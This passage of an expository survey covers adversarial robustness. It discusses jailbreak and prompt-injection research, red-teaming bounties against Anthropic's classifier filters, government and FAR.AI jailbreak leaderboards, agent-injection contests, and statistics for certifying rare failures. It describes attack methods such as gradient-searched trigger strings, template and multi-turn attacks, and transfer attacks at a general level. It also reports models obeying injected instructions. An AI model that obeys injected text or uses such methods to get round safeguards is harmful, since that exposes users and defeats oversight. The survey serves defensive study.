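*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On positions from 24 existing games of the ring attacker, the measured chance of a successful attack was 23.91%, compared with 70.44% for a purely convolutional network. But Ju, Wu and colleagues did not train a new attacker against their network, and KataGo's defences also looked good until someone trained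 a new attacker against them.

An amateur can easily counter the ring attack by capturing the attacker's small group of stones inside the ring first. A simple, robust way to play these positions therefore exists, but the programs did not learn it in general, despite their superhuman average performance and many training examples.

### Larger language models

The easiest way to vary a language model's capability is to change its size. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, mostly on tasks with two possible answers, such as whether an email is spam. The attacks searched for a short string of text that was most likely to change the model's answer when added to the input.

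Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion parameters. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one more than 50 times smaller. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no difference.

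Adversarial training helped models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds of training, each with 200 new attack texts, reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took so much more compute that they used more overall.

Larger models also stayed more robust when the attack changed slightly. After training on attack strings at the end of the input, they kept most of their robustness when the string appeared 90% of the way through, while small models improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted the attack when the string came at the beginning.

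Howe and colleagues then estimated s for spam detection. They plotted the compute needed for a 2% attack success rate against the compute used for adversarial training, both on logarithmic axes, and s is the slope of the curve. The slope was below 1 for every model size, which means that doubling both sides' compute favored the attacker.

However, the curves for larger models favoured the defender more. A defender who increases model size along with adversarial training could therefore do better than any single curve suggests, and Howe and colleagues think that attacks could eventually require more compute than defence. This extrapolates well beyond their data, and their figures for defence compute exclude the initial training of the larger model. A 2% attack success rate is also far too high for a high-stakes system, so the slope at a rate of one in a million matters more, and nobody has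 measured it.

### Why comparisons of size disagree

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 harmful prompts to each of seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models tended to resist more attacks, with a rank correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success. With only seven models, the correlation would have to be about −0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Niloy and Rahaman conclude that size does not predict robustness, but their data are too weak to show this.

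The models also came from five developers with different training methods, which could hide an effect of size. The results depended heavily on the scoring method, too. One model's attack success rate was 40.8% when scored with a list of refusal phrases and 18.4% when scored by a language model that read the answers. That language model was one of the seven under test, and nobody had properly checked its verdicts against human ones.

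In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) avoided mixing developers by comparing three sizes of one model, Qwen2.5. They borrowed the idea of a work factor, the amount of computation needed to break a system, from computer security. The table shows how many trillion arithmetic operations each attack needed on average to reach a 50% success rate.

| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Increase from smallest to largest |
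|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search for a trigger text | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times |
| Another language model rewrites the request | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times |
| Ready-made templates | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times |

The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, so it costs about 15 times as much to run. If that is taken as the defender's cost, s is about 1.1 for the gradient search and below 0.4 for the other two attacks. Even the gradient search became more expensive mainly because every step runs the target model. These exponents are rough, partly because the attack costs include an automatic judge whose size stayed the same. But the success rates also suggest little gain in robustness. After ten attempts, the templates had worked on 99% of requests to the smallest model and 94% of requests to the largest.

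Attackers can choose the method that needs the least compute, so the low exponents matter more than the high one. A modern data-centre chip can perform 23 trillion operations in less than a second. Attackers can also search for a trigger text on a small model and use it on a larger one, so the compute needed to find it does not depend on the target's size. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised trigger texts on the smallest model and tried them on a different one with 8 billion parameters, where they worked for 15% of requests.

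Further training sometimes made models easier to attack. For the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, the template attack needed 9.2 trillion operations before any training to follow instructions, 52.4 trillion after the first stage of that training, and 25.7 trillion after two more stages meant to improve the answers. Safety training of Qwen3-4B increased the computation needed for the template attack by only about 16%, and it raised the success rate of the gradient search from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the safety training used only natural-sounding prompts, whereas gradient search produces strange strings.

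### More time to think

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so a developer can give a model more computation without retraining it. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this protects OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini against adversarial attacks. The researchers did no adversarial training for the tasks they studied.

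In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same happened in most tests where the model read a web page containing hidden instructions. Sometimes the success rate rose with a little reasoning before falling with more, presumably because the model needed some computation to carry out the attacker's instruction.

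Longer reasoning did not help in every case:

- On requests for harmful information, an automated attacker kept succeeding within a few attempts. It often removed the harmful purpose from the request, and the answer to the reworded question might not break any rule. More reasoning cannot settle a case that the policy leaves open.
- Attackers who could set the numerical codes of their words freely, instead of choosing real words, succeeded almost every time with enough of them. Ordinary users do not have this access.
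- Some prompts made o1-mini reason less than usual, which left it more vulnerable.
- When a model reasoned for unusually long on a particular input, attacks succeeded more often, apparently because it was stuck in an unproductive loop.

Forty people also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, 15.6 to 16.8 at the middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. The number of attempts roughly doubled from lowest to highest, about the same improvement as Redwood's adversarial training achieved in the time per attack. If the highest level used more than twice as much computation as the lowest, the human attackers' effort grew more slowly than the defender's computation. The defender also has to run the extra reasoning on every query, including harmless ones.

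Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on 12 open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. They cut the reasoning off at a set length, or added the word "Wait" to prolong it. As the limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens (pieces of words), the share of injected instructions that the model QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Its failure rate therefore fell from about 65% to 25% with 160 times as much reasoning, which means each halving took about 40 times as much. At that rate, more reasoning alone could not reduce failures to one in a million. As in OpenAI's tests, more reasoning brought no clear gain on harmful requests.

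Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning can expose more forbidden material, because every extra token is another chance for it to appear. When they judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, one model's resistance to injected instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A secret key that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, but an injected instruction does no harm if the model mentions it and then ignores it. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial remedy if the model can use outside tools while it reasons.

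Extra reasoning seems to help less when a model misreads its input, and attacks on images are the clearest example. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on pictures altered to fool a different model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most reasoning tested reduced the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. The paper proposes that extra computation helps more when the attacked inputs resemble the training data, because a model cannot follow a safety instruction about a picture that it misreads.

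To test this, they told three related models to ignore any writing in a picture, then used gradients to alter the picture so that the model would repeat the writing. The instruction made the attack much harder on the model with the most adversarial training, had little effect on one with less, and made the attack easier on one with none. These results come from only two runs per condition. In another test, longer reasoning did little for a 20-billion-parameter model at first, but it helped substantially after McDonald and colleagues adversarially trained the part that processes images. Extra reasoning therefore seems to amplify the robustness a model already has, so defenders still need adversarial training.

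## Attacks on the safeguards of deployed language models

Companies that offer language models to the public train the models not to give dangerous answers. They also run filters, which are separate classifiers that block some questions and answers, much as Redwood's classifier blocked sentences. They test these safeguards by paying for red-teaming, organised attempts to make a system fail before real attackers do. In most of these tests, the red-teamers look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards on most forbidden requests in a domain such as biological weapons.

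### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a pair of filters for the company's Claude models. One reads the user's prompt and the other reads the model's answer. Anthropic trained them as follows:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that are allowed and forbidden. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
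2. Claude writes a large number of example prompts and answers of each kind.
3. Further processing translates these examples into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. The classifiers train on the results, together with a fixed set of harmless queries.

This method produces any number of labelled examples cheaply, whereas Redwood had to pay people to label every example. Anthropic can also change the constitution and retrain when a new kind of attack appears.

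The company first tested a prototype. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. None succeeded, but the prototype refused too many harmless queries and needed too much computation to be practical.

Anthropic tested an improved version of the classifiers with 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that worked from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and required 23.7% more computation.

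In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic reports about 3,700 hours of effort by 339 people, counting only the participants who got past at least one question, out of 13,960 who tried. If one forbidden answer counts as a failure, as in the definition of high-stakes reliability, 339 people made the system fail within a week. A universal jailbreak is a much narrower kind of failure, so a system that resists universal jailbreaks can still give many forbidden answers.

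The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers, and retrain the classifiers against any attack it found.

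### Reading the question and the answer together

The 2025 filters checked prompts and answers separately, so they could miss an answer that looked harmless by itself but was harmful as a reply to its prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. It checks the prompt first, then keeps checking the exchange as the model writes, and it can stop the answer at any point. It used about 50% more computation than the old pair of filters.

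To reduce computation, they split the work into two stages. A lightweight classifier reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which uses more computation and decides whether to block them. A false positive in the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't bother the user, so the first stage can be very sensitive. In the first version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. A false negative in the first stage is more serious, because the second classifier never sees that exchange.

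The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. A probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers inside the protected model while the model is writing. Those numbers exist anyway, so the extra work is tiny. In an example that Cunningham and colleagues give, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the two scores:

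final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination worked better than either part alone because the two parts tended to make different mistakes. Giving a filter access to the model's internal state is also one of the defences that Ball, Gluch and colleagues' theorem about weak filters does not rule out.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its new system increases computation by only about 1%. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. That is a tiny fraction of the rate for Redwood's filter, so false positives are no longer a serious obstacle to using such filters.

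### Whether the new filters are harder to break

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack four systems in turn. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as that of a model without safeguards. The table adds a 95% confidence interval for each rate.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by attackers | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval | Refusals on real traffic |
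|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 | 0.050% |

The intervals assume that vulnerabilities turn up independently and at a constant rate. The number found then follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of finding k when the expected number is λ is

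e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!.

The interval contains every λ for which a count at least as high as the one observed and a count at least as low each have a probability of at least 2.5%. For a count of 13, the interval is 6.9 to 22.2, and for a count of 2, it is 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the rates in the table.

The exchange classifier's measured rate is less than half that of the separate filters, but their intervals overlap almost completely, so the data do not show that it is harder to break. The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the final system were as easy to break as the old filters, a split at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old filters. Chance alone would produce a difference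 this large in this direction about 4.5% of the time. This is moderate evidence that the new designs as a group are better.

The comparison has other weaknesses. The filters protected different Claude models. Before the last two tests, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards, and gave attackers sample questions with the grading criteria. The samples led to better submissions, so the later systems may have faced stronger attacks. The queries are also not independent trials, because attackers learn from each one.

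The times needed for successful attacks are harder to interpret. Four attacks on the separate filters got answers to all eight questions, and their finders reported spending 27 hours on average. The only such attack on the exchange classifier took 100 hours. High-risk vulnerabilities in the two-stage system took 33 hours to find on average, and none yielded detailed enough answers to all eight questions. The one vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, out of an estimated 1,736 hours that all participants spent on that system. An average participant would therefore be very unlikely to break the final system in a week, but at least one person did so in less than a normal working week.

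The result depends on who is attacking. According to a footnote in the same paper, the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert red-teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, later reported that an automated search had also succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers.

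Some jailbreaks make the model less capable, which gives defenders a little extra protection. Two attacks on the old filters lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and 32.3% with the other. Defenders cannot count on this protection, since the loss varied widely between the two attacks.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software could act as jailbreaks, because even a perfect classifier cannot block traffic that never reaches it. A deployed system's failure rate therefore depends on its ordinary code as well as its trained models.

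### Results from government testers

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of tests on more than 30 AI systems. The institute's red team found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers obtained with these jailbreaks were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The effort required to break safeguards had grown, at least for some systems. The institute tested two leading models, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks on biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using a publicly known vulnerability. Breaking the second required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The institute attributes such progress to extra layers of safeguards, including monitoring like Anthropic's, and to companies finding and fixing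 jailbreaks faster.

This increase comes from comparing one pair of models in one of the most heavily defended domains. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. He also said that models with openly available weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who has the weights can remove the filters and undo much of the safety training, and the developer can't repair a copy it no longer controls.

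The institute also found that models' capability and robustness were only very weakly correlated. Differences in their scores on a test of science questions accounted for about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attacks from a public competition (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mainly on how much effort the company puts into them.

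Tests in 2026 have continued to find jailbreaks within hours. In May, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had got hacking advice from OpenAI's then-newest chatbot in about six hours. The security company Penligent reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation for the later GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

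### A leaderboard of safeguards

In July 2026 FAR.AI tested the leading models of four companies with the same attacks, which makes their safeguards easier to compare. FAR.AI used 1,000 random combinations of 67 mostly public techniques, plus 500 combinations chosen by an experienced red-teamer (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The forbidden requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain.

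The evaluation had three stages because testing every attack on every request would have been too expensive. Each attack first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of the full set of 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Total | Cost of finding one by random search |
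|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The two weaker models failed often. For Grok 4.5, more than three-quarters of the expert-chosen attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement of the results, finding a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain cost $24.

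As in the institute's tests, biology was better defended than other domains. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biological threats in any of the four models. Newer versions of a model were not always safer. Experts found 10 biological jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but in every other domain Grok 4.5 had about as many jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

The counts may be too low. Timm and colleagues used an automatic grader, and when people checked 600 of its verdicts, they found it had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If such misses are spread evenly, an attack that works on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold for counting as universal. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach that threshold. Missed jailbreaks probably don't explain the zeros, though, because people also read 200 responses from earlier Claude and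 GPT models and, after rechecking disputed cases, found no successful jailbreaks.

The figures of $58 and $278 are the amount spent on random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. Because this can't be calculated when no jailbreaks are found, Timm and colleagues calculated a lower bound instead. A search that should find three jailbreaks on average will find none 5% of the time, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. They therefore assumed that the true expected number was at most three, and concluded with 95% confidence that an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. The same figure appears for Grok 4.5 in biology, where the search also found nothing. The bound mainly reflects the size of the search, so the true cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 could be slightly or vastly higher.

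FAR.AI's random search also tested only 1,000 of the more than 100 million ways to combine the techniques. By the same calculation, up to 0.3% of the combinations could work even though none of the 1,000 did, and 0.3% would be at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Such a large number is less likely because the 500 expert-chosen attacks also failed, and on the weaker models those attacks succeeded 12 to 26 times as often as random ones.

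More importantly, the test excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Timm and colleagues left them out because they cost much more to run, but note that they can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. Their exclusion may explain why FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the UK institute had repeatedly found them in testing before the model's launch. OpenAI's fixes between the two tests could also have contributed.

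### Agents that read untrusted text

Language models increasingly work as agents, which read emails and web pages and take actions for a user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in that material for the agent to follow. The user may be innocent, so banning suspicious users does not help.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, has run large public contests in which people attack AI agents. In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, about 3.4%, and every agent failed at least once. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports on a later contest, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and found failures in all of them.

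In December 2026 Gray Swan began publishing a regular comparison, the Frontier Hazard Tracker. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for these public tests itself and controls the findings, although it also does private testing for AI companies. The table shows how often attackers compromised a model within 15 attempts, as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

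| Model | Compromised within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% |

The two Gemini models did best, with Anthropic's models close behind. An earlier Gemini model was one of the two that FAR.AI broke easily in July, but these results don't show that Google's safeguards improved in general. FAR.AI tested resistance to a malicious user, while this test measured resistance to malicious text.

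### What repeated attempts add up to

A rate of 2.3% within 15 attempts sounds low, but an attacker need not stop after 15. If every attempt had the same chance of success and the attempts were independent, 1,000 attempts would amount to about 67 rounds of 15. The chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.023)^(1000/15) ≈ 79%.

Real attempts are not independent, as Gray Swan's test of an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, shows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares them with two calculations.

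| Attempts | Measured success | If all attempts were independent with a 4.7% chance | If 37% of cases could not be broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 63% |

The assumption of independence fits fairly well for ten attempts but is far too pessimistic for a hundred. A likely reason is that some cases are much easier to attack than others. The last column is based on a model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of cases and no chance in the other 37%. In this model, the overall success rate levels off once attacks have succeeded in most of the easy cases.

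This simple model matches all three measurements, but it does not prove that the hard cases are safe. If each attempt on a hard case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 100 attempts per case would break only about 1% of them, which would barely change the table. After 10,000 attempts per case, about 63% would be broken.

Repeated attempts are more dangerous than they would be if each were independent, because attackers learn from their failures. Attackers can also practise on one system and then attack another with few attempts, since 15% to 50% of successful attacks on agents also work on other models, according to *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025).

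Attackers can also benefit from persisting within one conversation. Cisco, a network equipment company, compared single-message attacks with attacks spread over a conversation, as reported in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*. Spreading the attack over a conversation raised the success rate from 2.7% to 24.7% against GPT-5.4 and from 3.6% to 16.2% against Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it against three Amazon models, in one case from 64.9% to 30.9%. Single-message tests therefore cannot reliably predict the result of a longer attack, or even which model will resist it better.

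The 79% for Gemini 4 Argon is therefore an illustration, not a forecast. If the 2.3% comes from a few weak cases and everything else is secure, the success rate after 1,000 attempts might be only slightly higher. If attackers learn from earlier attempts, it could exceed 79%. Gray Swan would have to run the longer test to find out.

### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search that finds no jailbreak puts a lower bound on the effort needed to find one by that method. It does not show that none exists, and it is weak evidence of how much effort an attacker with a better method would need. In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attackers had defeated 12 published defences that had passed fixed tests. The two-stage version of Constitutional Classifiers likewise withstood its bounty programme, but the outside experts defeated it.

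The bounds are also modest for a serious attacker. FAR.AI's $14,200 is less than half of the $35,000 that Anthropic offered for a universal jailbreak in its later tests. An attacker pays for the search only once and can then use or sell the jailbreak until the developer notices and blocks it. FAR.AI says its result is "not a certificate of safety".

Making attacks harder can still prevent much harm. Someone with little skill may give up after an hour, and a longer attempt gives the developer more chances to notice the attacker. The UK institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable models buy time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, has worked on adversarial robustness for a decade and was until recently pessimistic about it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes him as now relatively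 optimistic that careful deployment can contain the risk of catastrophic misuse, because of layered monitoring and OpenAI's and Anthropic's strong results on weapons-related requests.

That optimism depends on all capable models having such safeguards. An attacker blocked by Claude Fable 5's safeguards can try Grok 4.5, for which FAR.AI found a universal jailbreak for $58, or download an open model. The UK institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so safeguards on closed models may not delay a determined attacker much longer than that.

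## How much testing a low failure rate requires

The most direct way to measure a failure rate is to run the system on many inputs drawn from its real conditions of use and count the failures. Confirming the low failure rates that high-stakes uses require usually takes far more inputs than anyone can check.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails independently with probability p on each trial. The chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to about 5% when pn reaches 3, since e⁻³ is about 0.05. A tester who sees no failures in n trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. FAR.AI used the same reasoning to put a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak.

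A test of 1,000 inputs with no failures only supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. A bound of one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and a bound of one in a billion takes three billion. If one failure occurs, the one-in-a-billion bound takes 4.7 billion trials, and if two occur it takes 6.3 billion.

To be likely to pass such a test, a system must fail much less often than the claimed rate. A system that fails once in a billion trials on average would get through three billion trials without a failure only 5% of the time. A system with a tenth of that failure rate would pass 74% of the time, and a 95% chance of passing requires a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the claimed one.

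Running three billion trials can be feasible. If each trial takes a tenth of a second, 1,000 computers would finish in three and a half days. But if a person has to judge every output, at ten seconds each, the judging would take more than 4,000 working years.

The same arithmetic explains why Redwood's test could not rank the four versions of its injury classifier. Three versions each missed 2 of the 2,447 injuries, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.01% to 0.30% for the true miss rate. The fourth missed 3, for an interval of 0.03% to 0.36%. If one version's true miss rate were half another's, and their misses were independent, a test would need about 58,000 injuries to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That would mean labelling about 2.4 million snippets.

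### The billion-hour target

Safety engineers faced this problem long before machine learning was common. The best-known requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not extravagant. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that just meets the target still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

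By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes three billion hours without a catastrophic failure. If each of the 1,000 aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would need 1,000 years to accumulate them. A system ten times worse than the target would have about a 40% chance of having no catastrophic failures in the fleet's 30 years of service, so even a record with none would be weak evidence that the system had met the target.

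In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion by calculating how long a tester would wait for a single failure (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait is still 114 years.

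Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive only one input a day in use. If a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the average wait falls to 1.3 years. This does not help with a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs every second. Testers can test image classifiers and chatbots faster by running many separate inputs in parallel. But Butler and Finelli note that a tester also has to decide whether each answer is correct. This is the slow part of testing a chatbot.

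Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment. One program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

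Reliability improves more slowly as testing and repair continue, because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only further testing can show that it has not. Retraining a neural network carries more of this risk than editing a line of code, since it can change the model's behaviour on any input.

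Another hope was redundancy, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than it predicts, because some inputs are hard for everyone. To show that joint failures are rare enough, a tester has to observe the combined system directly, which takes as long as testing a single program to the same failure rate. Using several neural networks has the same weakness, because an attack on one model often works on others.

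### What prior evidence has to add

A 95% confidence bound does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being good enough. That probability also depends on how likely a good system was before the test. Littlewood and Strigini used Bayes' theorem to combine the two kinds of evidence. If a system has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t is

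((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ,

where a and b describe the assessor's belief before the test. When a is 1, b works like hours of failure-free running that the assessor credits to the system in advance.

An assessor with no prior knowledge sets b to zero. The formula then gives a system that has run for t₀ without failure an even chance of lasting another t₀. After 1,000 hours without failure, the probability of a failure in the next 1,000 hours is one half, and an even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours without failure. If the test lasts 1,000 hours and the assessor wants an even chance of the system lasting a million, b has to be 999,000, so almost all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

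Prior evidence that strong is hard to find. One possible source is the development method's track record. If a method has produced an acceptable system in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next system still has about an 8% chance of falling short, assuming the new project resembles the old ones.

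Some complex products reach very high reliability. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers knew this from the service records of a great many switches. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that a developer who achieved the aviation target would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that no software has to be that reliable, and cited British nuclear guidelines under which assessors could never assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands.

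### 275 million miles

Among learned systems, driverless cars have come closest to meeting a demanding reliability target in the field. Their target is much easier to meet than the one for airliners. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 25 miles an hour is one death in about 3.7 million hours. That rate is about 270 times what the aviation standard allows for catastrophic failures.

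In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to match human drivers. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile and 95% confidence, the distance is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 275 million miles.

To show that self-driving cars are at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years, or about 275 million miles, without a death. This is a minimum, since cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have three deaths on average over that distance. A good chance of showing that cars with a death rate 20% below the human one are safer would require 11 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the corresponding distances for injuries are only 3.9 million and 161 million miles.

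Kalra and Paddock estimated that measuring a human-like death rate to within 20% would take 400 years. Derek Jones (2025), in a mailing-list discussion titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, called this estimate "just silly" because it assumed only 100 cars. He calculated that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the same 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Jones is right that the fleet size was arbitrary, but a larger fleet does not reduce the number of miles required. At the human rate, about 96 people would die over those miles, so a company would have to put the cars on public roads long before it had evidence that they were safe.

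### Conservative Bayesian replies

Nobody puts a car on the road knowing nothing about it, so the mileage could be lower if an assessor counted the earlier evidence. The difficulty is that Bayes' theorem asks for a full probability distribution over possible failure rates, and an assessor can rarely justify one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which needs only a partial belief:

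1. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal ε.
2. Of all the distributions that fit this statement, the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the claimed bound p after the test. When the test is free of failures, this distribution puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p.
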